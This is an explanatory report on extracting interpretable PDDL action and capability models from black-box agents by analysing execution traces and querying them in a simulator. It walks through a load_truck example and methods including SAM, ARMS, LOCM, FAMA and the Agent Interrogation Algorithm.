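# Learning interpretable symbolic models of black-box agents by questioning and observing them

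## What is a symbolic model of a black-box agent, and why extract one?

A symbolic model of an agent lists the things the agent can do. For each one, it gives the conditions that must hold beforehand and the changes that follow, in terms the reader already understands. Engineers have long written such models by hand for their own planning programs. This report covers methods for extracting them from black-box agents, which the assessor can observe or question but whose code and internal representations the assessor cannot read.

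Verma's 2022 dissertation abstract, *Data Efficient Paradigms for Personalized Assessment of Taskable AI Systems*, describes a manager who needs a symbolic model. The manager's logistics company has bought new delivery robots, and the manager does not know whether they understand a given task correctly or can carry it out safely. Reading the software would not help, even if the vendor allowed it. The manager would ask a human courier whether it is all right to carry refrigerated goods in an ordinary bag, and a "yes" would be a bad sign, particularly in summer. In *Learning Interpretable Models for Black-Box Agents*, Verma and Srivastava (2020) compare their method to this kind of interview, which an employer holds to find out whether a candidate can do a job.

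The manager may not be good at questioning the agent, though. Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2021), in *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents*, point out that most non-experts hesitate to question a new AI tool and often don't know which questions would reveal its limits. So in this line of work, a program questions the agent and gives the manager the finished model.

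### One action, written out

Suppose the robot can load trucks. A state is the situation around the robot at a given moment. A planning model describes a state with predicates, which are true-or-false properties of objects, such as at(package, location) or in(package, truck). It represents the state as the set of predicates that are true, and any predicate missing from the set counts as false. For example, with one package p1, one truck t1 and one depot l1, a state could be {at(p1, l1), at(t1, l1)}.

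The action load_truck, which Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2019), in *Asking the Right Questions*, take from a standard planning benchmark about logistics, involves a package, a truck and a location. Its preconditions, the things that must hold before the robot can execute it, are that the truck is at the location and that the package is there too. Its effects, the things it makes true or false, are that the package is in the truck and no longer at the location. In PDDL, the usual language for planning models, the entry looks like this:

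```
(:action load_truck
  :parameters   (?package ?truck ?location)
  :precondition (and (at ?truck ?location)
                     (at ?package ?location))
  :effect       (and (in ?package ?truck)
                     (not (at ?package ?location))))
```

The question marks show slots for objects. In English, if the truck and the package are at the same location and the robot loads the package, the package will be in the truck and no longer at that location.

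Working out what happens is then a matter of bookkeeping. Start from the state {at(p1, l1), at(t1, l1)} and apply load_truck(p1, t1, l1). Both preconditions are in the set, so the action can go ahead. Add in(p1, t1), delete at(p1, l1), and leave everything else alone. The new state is {at(t1, l1), in(p1, t1)}. A second attempt to load the same package fails, because at(p1, l1) is now false. (In ordinary speech a package inside a truck at the depot is still at the depot. In this model it is not, and a user who misses the convention will misread the entry.)

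This way of describing actions goes back to STRIPS, a planning system that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published in 1971. In 1998, Drew McDermott and colleagues introduced PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which keeps the preconditions and effects of STRIPS and adds features such as effects that occur only under a stated condition. An action model contains one entry for every action the agent can execute. Verma and colleagues write it as a pair M = ⟨P, A⟩, where P is the set of predicates and A is the set of actions. Each action has a header (its name and parameters), a set of preconditions and a set of effects.

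The predicate *at* has two slots and load_truck has three parameters, so there are 3 × 3 = 9 ways to fill *at* with the parameters of this one action, including nonsensical ones such as at(truck, truck). For each of the nine, the assessor must find out whether the action requires it to be true beforehand, requires it to be false, or has no such precondition, and whether the action makes it true, makes it false, or leaves it unchanged. A later section explains how an interrogation algorithm does this without asking about every combination.

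### What the assessor has to work with

An assessor of this kind usually begins with the names of the agent's actions, a simulator, and the user's vocabulary.

The names of an agent's commands are easy to get, since nobody could use an agent that did not publish its instruction set, but they reveal little on their own. *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings* (Verma, Karia and Srivastava, 2023) gives the example of a café robot with a command called pick-item. A customer who knows the command still cannot tell that the robot needs an empty arm and some battery charge, and must already be where the item is.

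The agent carries out instructions in the simulator while the assessor observes the result. In their 2021 capability paper, Verma and colleagues argue that it is reasonable to ask a vendor for simulator access, because developers of game-playing programs, autonomous cars and factory robots already build and test their systems in simulators, and a vendor can open the simulator to an assessor while keeping the software secret. That would suit a regulator as well as a customer. However, the extracted model describes how the agent behaves in simulation, so any difference between the simulated depot and the real one carries over into the model. Where mistakes do little harm, the café-robot method can also run on the real machine, without a simulator.

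The vocabulary is the set of predicates that the user understands, each with a test that decides whether it holds in a given state. The tests are necessary because a simulator stores coordinates, joint angles or pixels rather than facts like at(p1, l1). For a simulated table with toy blocks, Verma and colleagues define on(a, b) as true when block a is higher than block b and has the same horizontal coordinates. Running every test on a simulator state translates it into a state in the user's terms, and many different simulator states translate into the same one.

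They offer the block test as an example of how a vocabulary can be inaccurate. In a tower of three blocks, the top block passes the test for being "on" the bottom one, although it touches only the middle one. Omissions do more damage than inaccurate definitions. If the manager's vocabulary has no predicate for refrigerated goods or insulated bags, no model written in that vocabulary can answer the question about the groceries, however carefully the assessor questions the agent. Verma and colleagues acknowledge in *Asking the Right Questions* that the expressiveness of the vocabulary limits the scope and accuracy of what anyone can learn. They also assume that a STRIPS-like model in this vocabulary can express the agent's true model, which is a strong assumption for a machine that somebody else designed.

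### Environment, belief and ability

Two models of the same robot can look alike on the page and yet describe different things.

When the assessor has the agent execute a plan in a simulator and records the outcome, the resulting model describes how the actions work in the environment. The entry for load_truck then gives when loading succeeds and what it does to the package, regardless of what the robot expects to happen.

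An assessor can also ask the agent what it predicts would happen if it carried out a hypothetical plan from a hypothetical state, as Verma and Srivastava do in their 2020 paper. *Asking the Right Questions* keeps this as a variant for agents with a reliable built-in simulator, and describes the result as a model of the agent's self-assessment. "Belief" here can simply mean the predictions the agent computes. Suppose the robot wrongly predicts that it can load a package into a truck parked across town. A model of its beliefs would lack the precondition at(truck, location), while a model of the environment would include it, and both would be correct. The belief model explains the robot's bad plan, and the environment model predicts that the plan will fail. Verma and Srivastava explicitly make the additional assumption that the agent answers truthfully, which is needed to interpret its answers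 as beliefs.

Neither model shows what the agent can achieve when someone gives it a goal and it chooses its own actions, either by planning or by following a trained policy (a rule that picks an action in each state). Researchers in this area call such an achievement a capability. The capability paper illustrates it with a small video game modelled on *The Legend of Zelda*, in which the hero, Link, must defeat the monster Ganon and leave through a locked door. The agent's actions are keystrokes. Srivastava and Verma's tutorial slides, *User-Driven Capability Assessment of Taskable AI Systems*, list the five keys W, A, S, D and E beside what a user would want to know, such as whether the agent can pick up the key or defeat Ganon. Even a flawless action model of the five keys would not tell the user this, because the answer depends on how well the agent plays. Two agents with identical actions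 can have different capabilities, and a software update can change an agent's capabilities while its actions stay the same.

In *Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities*, Bramblett, Karia and colleagues (2025) tested an agent built on the language model GPT-4.1-mini in a seven-by-seven grid with locked doors, lava and a blue key in the south-west quarter. When told to get the key, the agent succeeded about 80% of the time from the north-west quarter but failed when it started near the key. Nobody could have predicted this from the rules of the grid, which should, if anything, make the nearer start easier.

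So we can't say whether the model is accurate until we specify which of these things it is meant to describe. This difficulty arises again when we evaluate the accuracy results.

### What a user can do with the model

The same bookkeeping works for a whole plan. With entries for driving and unloading as well, the manager can trace a plan to move a package from l1 to l2 and see where the package ends up, or which step fails. To answer a what-if question, such as what would have happened if the truck had been at the other depot, the manager repeats the calculation from a different starting state.

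To judge whether a task is within reach, a planning program searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to the goal. If the model contains no action that moves a truck, no plan will get p1 into a truck that is somewhere else, and the manager need not try. A plan found with an action model shows only that *some* planner could reach the goal using the robot's actions, and the robot's own planner may be too poor to do so. A manager who intends to give the robot a goal and leave the planning to it therefore needs a capability model.

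To answer what-if questions, a model must also do more than match past behaviour well, because the questions concern situations that may never have come up. *Learning Causal Models of Autonomous Agents using Interventions* (Verma and Srivastava, 2021) addresses this problem. According to Verma, the models that the group learned by questioning an agent capture the correct causal relations in its behaviour, unlike models learned from observation alone.

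The model can also help explain the agent's behavior. If someone asks why the robot drove to the depot first, the answer is that load_truck requires the truck to be where the package is. A person who asks such a question often has a different picture of the robot in mind. Model reconciliation identifies which parts of that picture to change so that the plan makes sense to them. Work on reconciliation has generally assumed that the agent's own model is known. Verma and colleagues suggest, in the café-robot paper, that an extracted model could support explanation methods that need an explicit model.

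Models also go out of date. If the robot learns on the job or receives an update, the manufacturer's documentation may no longer be accurate. Verma and Srivastava gave this as a main reason for questioning the agent instead of relying on old recordings, because the assessor can question it again after a change.

### Where the research comes from

Work on learning the preconditions and effects of actions is much older than work on assessing black boxes. Yolanda Gil's 1994 paper *Learning by Experimentation* was about gradually repairing incomplete planning models, and from the 2000s on several groups developed ways to learn action models from traces, which are recorded sequences of states, with or without the actions between them. Verma and colleagues cite applications in robot navigation and in modelling how people play games. They describe their own method as the first, to their knowledge,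 to generate a strategy of queries for inferring such a model from a black-box agent. A query is a question put to the agent, usually a starting state and a plan to execute.

That contribution began the programme at Arizona State University, in Siddharth Srivastava's laboratory. *Asking the Right Questions* appeared as a preprint in December 2019 and in the AAAI conference proceedings in May 2021. It dealt with agents that do not change, in environments that the assessor can fully observe and where every action has a fixed outcome. Verma (2024), in *Data Efficient Paradigms for Personalized Assessment of Black-Box Taskable AI Systems*, lists the group's later work. In 2022 the group published the method for discovering capabilities and a method for updating an old model after the agent has changed, without restarting the questioning from scratch. In 2023 it extended the approach to actions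 with random outcomes. Because all of this work comes from one group, largely the same people designed the methods and the tests of them. The 2025 paper by Bramblett and colleagues continues the programme with agents built on language models and vision-language models, and no longer requires the agent to supply a list of its capabilities in advance.

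## What can be learned from recordings of the agent's behaviour alone?

Suppose the vendor refuses access to the simulator, and the manager has only logs of the robot's past deliveries. These logs are traces, and the manager cannot choose what they contain. Most people who wrote programs to learn action models from traces wanted the models for planning, because writing one by hand is slow even for experts. An assessor can use the same programs but has to read their output differently, because planning requires only some plan that works, and an assessor also wants to know what the robot cannot do.

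Traces record what happened, not what the robot expected, so a model learned from them describes the environment rather than the robot's beliefs.

### Ruling preconditions out and effects in

The easiest case is a complete trace, in which the log contains every action and, before and after each one, the truth of every predicate in the vocabulary. Stern and Juba (2017), in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, cut such traces into triples of a state, an action and the state that followed. Building on earlier work by Wang and by Walsh and Littman, they drew three conclusions from each triple:

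- If a fact did not hold just before the action succeeded, it is not a precondition.
- If a fact did not hold just after the action, it is not an effect.
- If a fact held after the action but not before, it is an effect.

A fact here can be negative, such as "the package is not in the truck". The algorithm, now known as SAM (Safe Action Model learning), starts from the most cautious entry possible, with every fact as a precondition and no effects. It then uses each triple to remove preconditions or add effects.

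The 2017 version treated loading package p1 and loading package p2 as unrelated actions, so it needed recordings of both. The version in *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (Juba, Le and Stern, 2021) applies whatever it learns from one package to all packages.

In the load_truck example, the vocabulary has four predicates, one of which is the truck's colour. The log contains three loadings with different packages and locations, and the truck happened to be red each time. The log later records a fourth loading, with a blue truck.

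| Predicate | Before loadings 1–3 | After loadings 1–3 | Before loading 4 | After loading 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at(package, location) | true | false | true | false |
| at(truck, location) | true | true | true | true |
| in(package, truck) | false | true | false | true |
| red(truck) | true | true | false | false |

With negations there are eight candidate preconditions. The first three loadings eliminate four of them (for instance, the package cannot need to be in the truck already, because it never was). They also establish two effects, since the package went into the truck and ceased to be at the location. This gives the following entry:

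```
(:action load_truck
  :parameters   (?package ?truck ?location)
  :precondition (and (at ?package ?location)
                     (at ?truck ?location)
                     (not (in ?package ?truck))
                     (red ?truck))
  :effect       (and (in ?package ?truck)
                     (not (at ?package ?location))))
```

According to this entry, the robot can load only red trucks. The fourth loading succeeded with a truck that was not red, so the algorithm removes (red ?truck), and no later trace can restore it. The algorithm keeps the condition that the package is not already in the truck. This condition is not in the hand-written entry, but it is harmless because a package at the depot is never in a truck under this model's conventions.

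Stern and Juba show the same thing with a truck that drives from A to B. After one recorded trip, the model allows the drive only when the package is where it was on that trip, and a second trip with the package elsewhere removes the condition.

### Why plans made with the cautious model work

The model in the red-truck example is wrong, but it never leads to a failed plan. Juba and colleagues call a learned model safe if, whenever it allows an action in a state, the true model also allows that action and predicts the same next state. They prove that SAM produces a safe model whenever its assumptions hold.

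The algorithm starts with every possible fact in its list of candidate preconditions and deletes one only after the action has succeeded without it. It therefore never deletes a true precondition.

The algorithm can miss an effect if the fact it makes true already held before every recorded execution. In the first three recordings, for example, the truck was already red before each loading, so we can't tell whether loading paints it red. But the algorithm keeps any such fact as a precondition. The model therefore allows loading only when the truck is already red, and then it doesn't matter whether loading also paints it.

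Juba and colleagues also prove that no other provably safe model learned from the same recordings allows more than this one. So even a cleverer algorithm could not have safely dropped the red-truck condition after three recordings.

SAM's assumptions matter a good deal for a black box. Every action must have a fixed outcome, its preconditions must be a plain list of facts that all have to hold, and the log must record everything relevant. If loading needs a charged battery but the vocabulary has no predicate for battery charge, the log will contain only successful loadings, and the "safe" model will allow loading even when the battery is flat and the action will fail. SAM also assumes that each slot of an action holds a different object. If the same location fills two slots, a change at that location could belong to either. An extended version handles this by allowing the action only where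 its effects are certain, but the number of special cases it writes into the model can grow exponentially.

### How many traces are enough

Safety says nothing about usefulness, since a model that allows no actions at all is perfectly safe. Juba and colleagues therefore also calculate how many traces make it likely that the model can solve most new tasks. The number m is enough if

```
m ≥ (1/ε) · ( 2 ln 3 · N + ln(1/δ) )

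N = Σ over F, A of  Π over t of  arity(A, t)^arity(F, t)
```

Here ε is the share of solvable tasks that the learned model may fail to solve, and δ is the risk that it fails on a larger share because the traces are unrepresentative. N is the number of ways to fill the predicates' slots with the actions' parameters. For one predicate F and one action A, this number is the product of arity(A, t)^arity(F, t) over all object types t, where arity(A, t) is the number of parameters of type t in the action and arity(F, t) is the number of slots of type t in the predicate.

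The formula comes from bounding the probability that a bad model fits all m observed traces. A model is bad if its preconditions would forbid some step in at least a share ε of all traces. Each new trace contradicts a bad model with probability at least ε, so the model fits all m traces with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). Each of the N fillings can be positive, negative or absent, both as a precondition and as an effect, so there are 3^(2N) possible models. The probability that any bad model fits all the traces is therefore at most 3^(2N) · e^(−εm). Requiring this bound to be no greater than δ and solving for m gives the formula.

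For a small depot with the actions move, load and unload, Juba and colleagues report that 324 traces are enough when ε and δ are both 5%. That figure corresponds to N = 6, counting two ways to fill *at* for move, which has two locations, and one way to fill each of *at* and *on* for load and for unload. (This counts *at* only for trucks. Their example also uses it for packages, which would make N = 8 and raise the requirement to 412 traces.) Each additional filling requires about 44 more traces. A colour predicate for trucks applies to all three actions, so it adds about 130 traces, whether or not colour affects what the robot does.

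The 2017 formula required many more traces because it depended on the number of objects. The number was (2 ln d · |A| / ε) · (|X| + log₂(2|A|/δ)), where X is the set of state variables, d is the largest number of values any variable can take, and A is the set of actions, counting each combination of objects separately. For one truck, one package and three places, with twelve such actions, this is about 7,300 traces at the same 5% levels.

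In practice, far fewer can be enough. Juba and colleagues tested SAM on twelve domains from the International Planning Competition. It recovered the true model from a single trace in eleven of them and from two traces in the other. In a puzzle about robots painting floor tiles, SAM needed 16 recorded actions, while FAMA, an earlier learner described below, needed 52.

An assessor should expect worse results than these. The experimenters fed in recorded actions one at a time and stopped when the learned model matched the true one, but an assessor has no true model to compare with and would not know when to stop. The benchmark domains also have only three to ten predicates each, which their designers picked because the actions depend on them. A user's vocabulary would contain more irrelevant predicates, such as red(truck), and each could seem relevant to an action by coincidence.

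The formula also requires the new tasks to come from the same mix as the recorded ones. If the depot buys a fleet of blue trucks, the model remains safe but may become useless. Stern and Juba point out that if the robot produced the traces with its own planner, the guarantee covers only tasks that this planner could have solved.

### What "no plan" means

When a planner finds no plan with the learned model, the robot may still be able to do the task. Stern and Juba calculate how likely this is. If a share μ of tasks is solvable and the planner finds no plan for a share ε of those, the chance that a "no plan" answer is wrong is εμ / (1 − (1 − ε)μ).

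If half of all tasks are solvable and ε is 5%, just under 5% of the model's "no plan" answers are wrong. If 90% of tasks are solvable, that share rises to 31%, because few tasks are impossible and the model's misses make up a large part of the "no plan" answers. To bring it back to 5%, ε would have to fall to about 0.6%, and the small depot would need roughly 2,800 traces instead of 324. So the cautious model is far more reliable about what the robot can do than about what it can't.

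### Traces with missing states or actions

Real logs are rarely complete. A dispatch system may record every command but not the state of the depot between commands, or a camera may record the depot but not the commands. Several learners can use such incomplete logs, but they do not offer the safety guarantee.

ARMS (Action-Relation Modelling System), which Yang, Wu and Jiang (2007) presented in *Learning action models from plan examples using weighted MAX-SAT*, needs the initial state, the goal that the plan achieved, and the sequence of actions with the objects involved. States in between help but are optional. ARMS treats every possible entry in the model, such as "load_truck requires at(truck, location)", as a true-or-false statement and collects constraints on these statements. Some constraints follow from how STRIPS actions work. For example, an action cannot add a fact that it already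 requires. Others come from observed facts, since some earlier action must have produced a fact that appears midway through a plan. The rest come from pairs of actions that often occur together. If the robot regularly moves a truck and then loads it, ARMS adds a constraint that the two actions are connected, for example because moving the truck brings about a fact that loading requires. The constraints can conflict, so each gets a weight, and a standard weighted MAX-SAT solver looks for the set of entries that satisfies the constraints with the greatest total weight. Yang and colleagues don't claim that the result is fully correct and offer it as a starting point for human editors. With a black box, two actions may also occur together only out of habit. If a robot always checks its messages before loading, ARMS would try to connect the two actions even though neither depends on the other.

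LOCM, described in *Acquisition of Object-Centred Domain Models from Planning Examples* (Cresswell, McCluskey and West, 2009), learns from action sequences without any record of states. It assumes that every object of a given kind moves through the same small set of conditions, and that each action takes it from one to another. LOCM builds this finite-state machine from the order of the actions. Suppose that packages in the log alternate between loading and unloading. Loading must leave a package in the condition that unloading requires, and unloading must leave it in the condition that loading requires, so a package has two conditions. LOCM then compares the other objects involved in these actions. A package always comes out of the truck it went into, so its "loaded" condition must record which truck it is in. The finished model has predicates with names like package_state1(package, truck),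 and a person has to work out that this one means "in".

In a domain about changing tyres, LOCM needed 125 recorded steps to find the machines and 2,327 to find which objects they keep track of, and the resulting model still had three flaws of this second kind. In a delivery domain it needed 205 and 3,046 steps, and it failed to distinguish trucks with a driver from trucks without one. LOCM also misses preconditions about facts that never change, such as whether a road connects two places. *Generalised Domain Model Acquisition from Action Traces* (Cresswell and Gregory, 2011) extended the method to objects that need several machines at once, so it could learn models of more domains.

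FAMA can learn a model without observing any of the actions taken. In the most extreme case, *Learning action models with minimal observability* (Aineto, Jiménez Celorrio and Onaindia, 2019) gives it only the complete initial state, part of the final state, and the names and parameters of the actions. FAMA turns learning into a planning problem that an ordinary planner can solve. The first steps of the planner's solution build the model by inserting one precondition or effect at a time. The remaining steps execute the actions as the model defines them and check that they reproduce whatever the trace contains. In one example, a robot reverses a tower of two blocks in four moves, and the trace contains two of the moves and none of the states in between. The planner has to fill in the missing moves while working out what all the moves do. The action that stacks one block on another has 4,194,304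 possible definitions. A planner suits this problem because the number of missing moves is unknown, whereas the solvers used by methods like ARMS need the plan's length in advance.

### Noise, numbers and images

The discussion so far has assumed that every recorded fact is correct. SAM learns quickly because it rules out a precondition after a single counterexample, but this also makes it fragile to errors. If a camera misses the truck during one successful loading, the algorithm concludes that loading does not need a truck at the location and permanently removes a real precondition. Juba and colleagues expect that their method could cope with random errors that occur at a known rate, or at the same rate for every predicate, but the guarantee would then hold only with high probability. They think a safe model is impossible to learn if actions also have random outcomes and the error rates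 are unknown and differ between predicates, because an unreliable sensor reading cannot then be distinguished from a fact that merely tends to accompany the action.

Other learners are designed to handle noise and produce approximate models. Aineto and colleagues describe one that trains a classifier to predict how each action changes the state, then derives explicit rules from it. Its error rate fell below 0.1 in five domains after 5,000 training examples, with at most 5% of the observations wrong and as few as 10% of the facts visible. That is reasonable for such poor data, but it takes hundreds of times as many examples as SAM needed on clean traces. Another system asks members of the public to label possible preconditions and effects as true or false. It was at least 80% accurate with about 30 traces in which most states were empty. The labels add information that a log lacks, because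 people know that an absent truck can't be loaded even if they have never seen anyone try.

Quantities such as fuel or weight do not fit into true-or-false predicates. *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* (2023) extends the cautious approach to such quantities, again using complete traces of successful plans, and passes the learned model to a planner that handles numbers. Its definition of safety applies only if the learning process is free of numerical errors, which is not trivial to ensure in software that fits formulas to measurements.

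Masataro Asai and Christian Muise showed in 2020 that a program can learn a PDDL model from images, without anyone supplying predicates. Juba and colleagues call the result impressive but note that it still permits plans whose actions fail. A manager would also have to work out what the learned predicates mean, as with the names LOCM invents.

### What successful behaviour leaves out

After four recorded loadings, at(truck, location) has held before every one, just as red(truck) had after three. We know that the location is a real requirement and the colour was a coincidence only because we know about trucks, and nothing in the log distinguishes the two. Three candidate preconditions remain, and any subset of them fits the recordings, so there are eight possible versions, including one with no preconditions.

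This is a general problem because, as Juba and colleagues observe, a model with the right effects and no preconditions is consistent with every trace that the true model could produce. FAMA guarantees only this kind of consistency. It begins with empty preconditions and must add any fact that an action deletes, such as the package being at the location, but a log of successes never forces it to require that the truck be there too. A robot planning with this model could then try to load a truck that is parked across town. SAM makes the opposite choice and keeps every condition that it cannot rule out, but the log does not show whether the action needs all of them.

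A failed attempt could answer it. Suppose the package is at the depot and not yet in a truck, the truck is somewhere else, and the loading fails. The truck's location is the only remaining candidate that was false, so it must be a precondition. (If several candidates had been false, the failure would show only that at least one of them matters.)

Logs of competent behaviour seldom contain failed actions, because a robot that knows an action's preconditions has no reason to attempt it when they don't hold. Stern and Juba deliberately exclude failures because they have in mind settings where a failed action is unacceptable, such as tiny robots delivering drugs inside a patient. Even the successful actions show little variety when the robot is pursuing goals. Cresswell and colleagues note that random action sequences are in one sense more informative than purposeful ones, since they are likely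 to include more of the possible orderings.

*Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024) deals with the ambiguity by keeping all the models that fit the demonstrations. From this set it derives a cautious model, which is sound (it includes only what the agent can do), and an optimistic model, which is complete (it includes everything the agent can do). The optimistic model can also learn from failed demonstrations. Its plans may not work, but if it yields no plan for a task, no plan exists. It is therefore the right model for a regulator who wants to know whether the robot could ever do something dangerous, while the manager who wants tomorrow's deliveries to arrive should use the cautious one.

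An assessor can't tell from the recordings which of the two models is right where they disagree. More logs of the same kind may never settle it, since a well-run depot can operate for years without anyone telling the robot to load a truck that isn't there. To find out what would happen if someone did, the assessor has to question the robot.

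## How can an algorithm choose questions that identify the agent's action model?

Suppose the vendor gives the assessor access to the simulator after all. The assessor can now put the truck at one depot and the package at another, tell the robot to load, and observe the result. But there are far too many possible experiments to try them all, and most would reveal nothing new. The Agent Interrogation Algorithm, which Verma and colleagues introduced in *Asking the Right Questions*, automatically chooses each new experiment using the results so far.

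### How many models are possible

For each fact and action, there are three possibilities for the precondition and three for the effect. Verma and colleagues allow seven of the nine combinations. They exclude the two in which the action brings about something it already requires, because such an effect changes nothing.

Each pair of a fact and an action therefore multiplies the number of possible models by seven. Two actions and five facts make ten pairs, which gives 7^10 = 282,475,249 models. Counting all nine combinations, as Verma and colleagues do in their conference talk, would give about 3.5 billion. The logistics benchmark that load_truck comes from has six actions and 18 facts, which make 108 pairs and more than 10^91 possible models.

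The assessor can't test these models one by one. Asking the robot directly about each of the 108 pairs would not work either, because a simulator has no list of preconditions to consult and can only execute a plan and show the result.

### Filling in one place at a time

The algorithm treats a model as a set of blanks to fill in. Each blank corresponds to a triple ⟨p, a, l⟩, which Verma and colleagues call a pal tuple. It consists of a predicate p (with its slots filled by the action's parameters), an action a, and a location l, which here means either "precondition" or "effect". The algorithm assigns each pal tuple one of three signs: positive, negative or absent. For example, load_truck and the three facts at(package, location), at(truck, location) and in(package, truck) give six pal tuples.

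During the questioning, some places are filled and others are still blank. A blank means that the algorithm has not examined that place yet, while "absent" is a finding, for example that loading does not depend on the truck's colour.

These partial models form a lattice. The model with every place blank is at the top, each step down fills one more place in one of the three possible ways, and the complete models are at the bottom. A wrong entry stays wrong however the remaining places are filled, so when the algorithm rejects a partial model, it also rejects every model below it, of which there are 3^n at n levels down.

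In the load_truck example, six places with three signs each give 729 complete models, or 343 without the redundant combinations. If the robot loads a package while the truck is at the location, loading can't require the truck to be somewhere else, which eliminates 243 of the 729 models. The algorithm keeps only the partial models that are still possible at the current level and never builds the full lattice, whose size can be doubly exponential in the number of predicates and actions.

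### Finding a question on which two candidates disagree

A query in this algorithm consists of a starting state and a plan. The agent executes as much of the plan as it can, and the answer is the number of steps it completed and the state it ended in. For instance, the assessor might put the truck and the package at l1 and tell the robot to load the package, drive to l2 and unload. If the robot could not unload, the answer would be two steps and a final state with the package in the truck at l2.

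A query is only useful if two of the remaining candidates predict different answers to it. Suppose that the algorithm has already established that load_truck requires the truck to be at the location and puts the package in the truck. It now examines whether the package must be at the location too. Two of the candidates are:

- Model 1, which requires the package to be at the location.
- Model 2, which has no such precondition.

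To find a query that distinguishes them, the algorithm sets up a planning problem in which the goal is that the two candidates disagree. The planning problem contains two copies of the world, one for each candidate, and defines every action like this:

```
load_truck(package, truck, location)
  allowed if:        model 1 or model 2 allows it
  if both allow it:  apply model 1's effects to copy 1
                     and model 2's effects to copy 2
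  if only one does:  make "disagree" true

goal:  "disagree" is true, or some fact is true in one copy
       and false in the other
```

An ordinary planner can solve this problem. Verma and colleagues mainly used Fast Downward, and another planner gave similar results. The starting state comes from a list that the experimenters collected beforehand by letting the agent act at random in the simulator. The algorithm goes through the list until the planner finds a plan from one of the states.

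For Models 1 and 2, a suitable state has the truck at l1 and the package somewhere else. The plan is the single step load_truck(p1, t1, l1), which can be executed under Model 2 but not under Model 1.

If the candidates instead disagreed about whether loading removes the package from the location, the planner would need a state with both the truck and the package at l1. After one load action, at(p1, l1) would be true in one copy and false in the other.

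### Rejecting candidates that predict the wrong outcome

Once the planner finds a query, the agent tries to execute the plan in the simulator. If the agent completes it, a candidate model passes only if it also allows the whole plan and predicts a final state that agrees with the agent's actual final state. The comparison ignores facts that the partial model does not cover yet. If only one candidate passes, the algorithm rejects the other.

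This works well for effects. Suppose the robot loads package p1 into truck t1 while both are at l1. The simulator then shows p1 in t1 and no longer at l1. For each effect, the table compares this outcome with the one predicted under each of the three possible signs.

| Fact after loading | Predicted if positive | Predicted if negative | Predicted if absent | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at(p1, l1) | true | false | true | false |
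| in(p1, t1) | true | false | false | true |
| at(t1, l1) | true | false | true | true |

Only "negative" fits for the package's location, and only "positive" fits for the package being in the truck. Both "positive" and "absent" fit for the truck's location, and no experiment could distinguish them, because loading already requires the truck to be there. The same query tests all three facts, and the program stores the agent's answers to avoid repeating queries.

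### When the agent cannot execute the plan

Preconditions are harder to identify. In the query for Models 1 and 2, the package is not at l1, and the robot fails to load it. This failure is consistent with Model 1 but doesn't prove it, because the partial model still has blank places, and one of them could be responsible.

Verma and colleagues show how this can happen. Suppose the algorithm has not yet considered the package's location and compares a candidate in which loading puts the package in the truck with one in which loading has no effect. The planner may choose a starting state with the truck at l1 but no package there. The robot then fails to load for a reason unrelated to the candidates' disagreement. The algorithm therefore does not reject any candidate when the agent stops partway through a plan.

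But under this rule, the algorithm can never confirm a positive precondition just by comparing candidates. To distinguish "required" from "absent", it must have the agent attempt the action without the fact. If the fact is required, the attempt fails and the algorithm rejects nothing.

The algorithm therefore investigates the failed action separately. It searches its list for a state where the agent can execute the action and that contains all the facts of the failed state, plus others. In the example, this is a state with both the truck and the package at l1. Any fact that is false in this state can't be a positive precondition, as Stern and Juba also inferred from traces. The algorithm then changes one fact at a time and checks whether the action still works.

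*Learning Interpretable Action Models of Simulated Agents Through Agent Interrogation* (Marpally, 2021), a master's thesis by one of the paper's authors, describes a version that reduces the state to the minimum the action needs. Loading fails if the assessor takes away either the package or the truck, so the location of each is a precondition. To check for a negative precondition, the assessor can add a fact. If the robot can still load when in(p1, t1) is already true, loading does not require that fact to be false. A few trials like these fill all three precondition places for load_truck.

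The 2021 paper describes this step differently, and following its wording gives the wrong result here. In that version, the algorithm adds the missing facts to the failed state and marks a fact as "absent" if the agent can then execute the action. Adding the package makes loading possible, so the algorithm would mark the package's presence as not required for loading. The description probably leaves something out, since the program recovered correct models in the experiments.

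### Loading the same package twice

Verma and colleagues introduce their method with a different query about Models 1 and 2: what would happen if the robot loaded p1 into t1 at l1 twice? As we saw when tracing load_truck by hand, the robot completes only the first loading.

| Model of load_truck | Preconditions | Effects | Predicted steps completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| True model | truck and package at location | package in truck, package not at location | 1 |
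| Model 1 | truck and package at location | package in truck | 2 |
| Model 2 | truck at location | package in truck | 2 |

The second loading shows that both candidates are missing an effect. Neither removes the package from l1, so both predict that the robot can load it again.

However, the query can't distinguish Model 1 from Model 2, although the paper presents it in that context, because both predict two successful loadings and the same final state. The query the planner found earlier, a single loading attempt with the package somewhere else, does separate them.

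The algorithm's rule would not count the double loading against either model, because the robot does not finish the plan. A single loading is more informative because the robot completes it, and the package is no longer at l1 in the final state, which contradicts both models' predictions.

### Blank places can mislead the comparison

A blank place can make the correct candidate look wrong even when the agent completes a plan. In Marpally's example, a robot picks up blocks from a table and puts them down. The algorithm is comparing a correct candidate, in which a block must be on the table to be picked up, with an incorrect one, in which the block must be off the table. The algorithm has not yet examined what putting a block down does.

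Suppose the query starts with a block off the table and tells the robot to put it down and then pick it up. The real robot completes both steps, and the block ends up off the table again. In the correct candidate, putting the block down has no effect yet, so the block stays off the table and the candidate predicts that picking it up will fail. The wrong candidate predicts that both steps will succeed and that the block will end up off the table. This matches what the robot did, so the algorithm would reject the correct candidate.

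To prevent this, the algorithm adds a temporary predicate that stands for "unknown" when it sets up the planning problem. Putting down a block requires this predicate to be true, because the algorithm has not yet determined how that action relates to the block being on the table. The predicate is false at the start, so neither candidate allows the first step of the misleading plan, and the planner has to find a different query.

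Marpally also has the algorithm examine preconditions before effects. The paper says the order does not matter for correctness, but one of its lemmas shows why starting with effects would be useless. While the model is blank, every action has "unknown" as a precondition, so no query can test an effect.

### What the three theorems guarantee

Verma and colleagues prove three theorems about the algorithm, assuming that the agent does not change, its actions have fixed outcomes and the environment is fully observable. Srivastava and Verma add that the user's vocabulary must match the simulator's and that the agent must supply a list of its actions. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator must also be free of errors.

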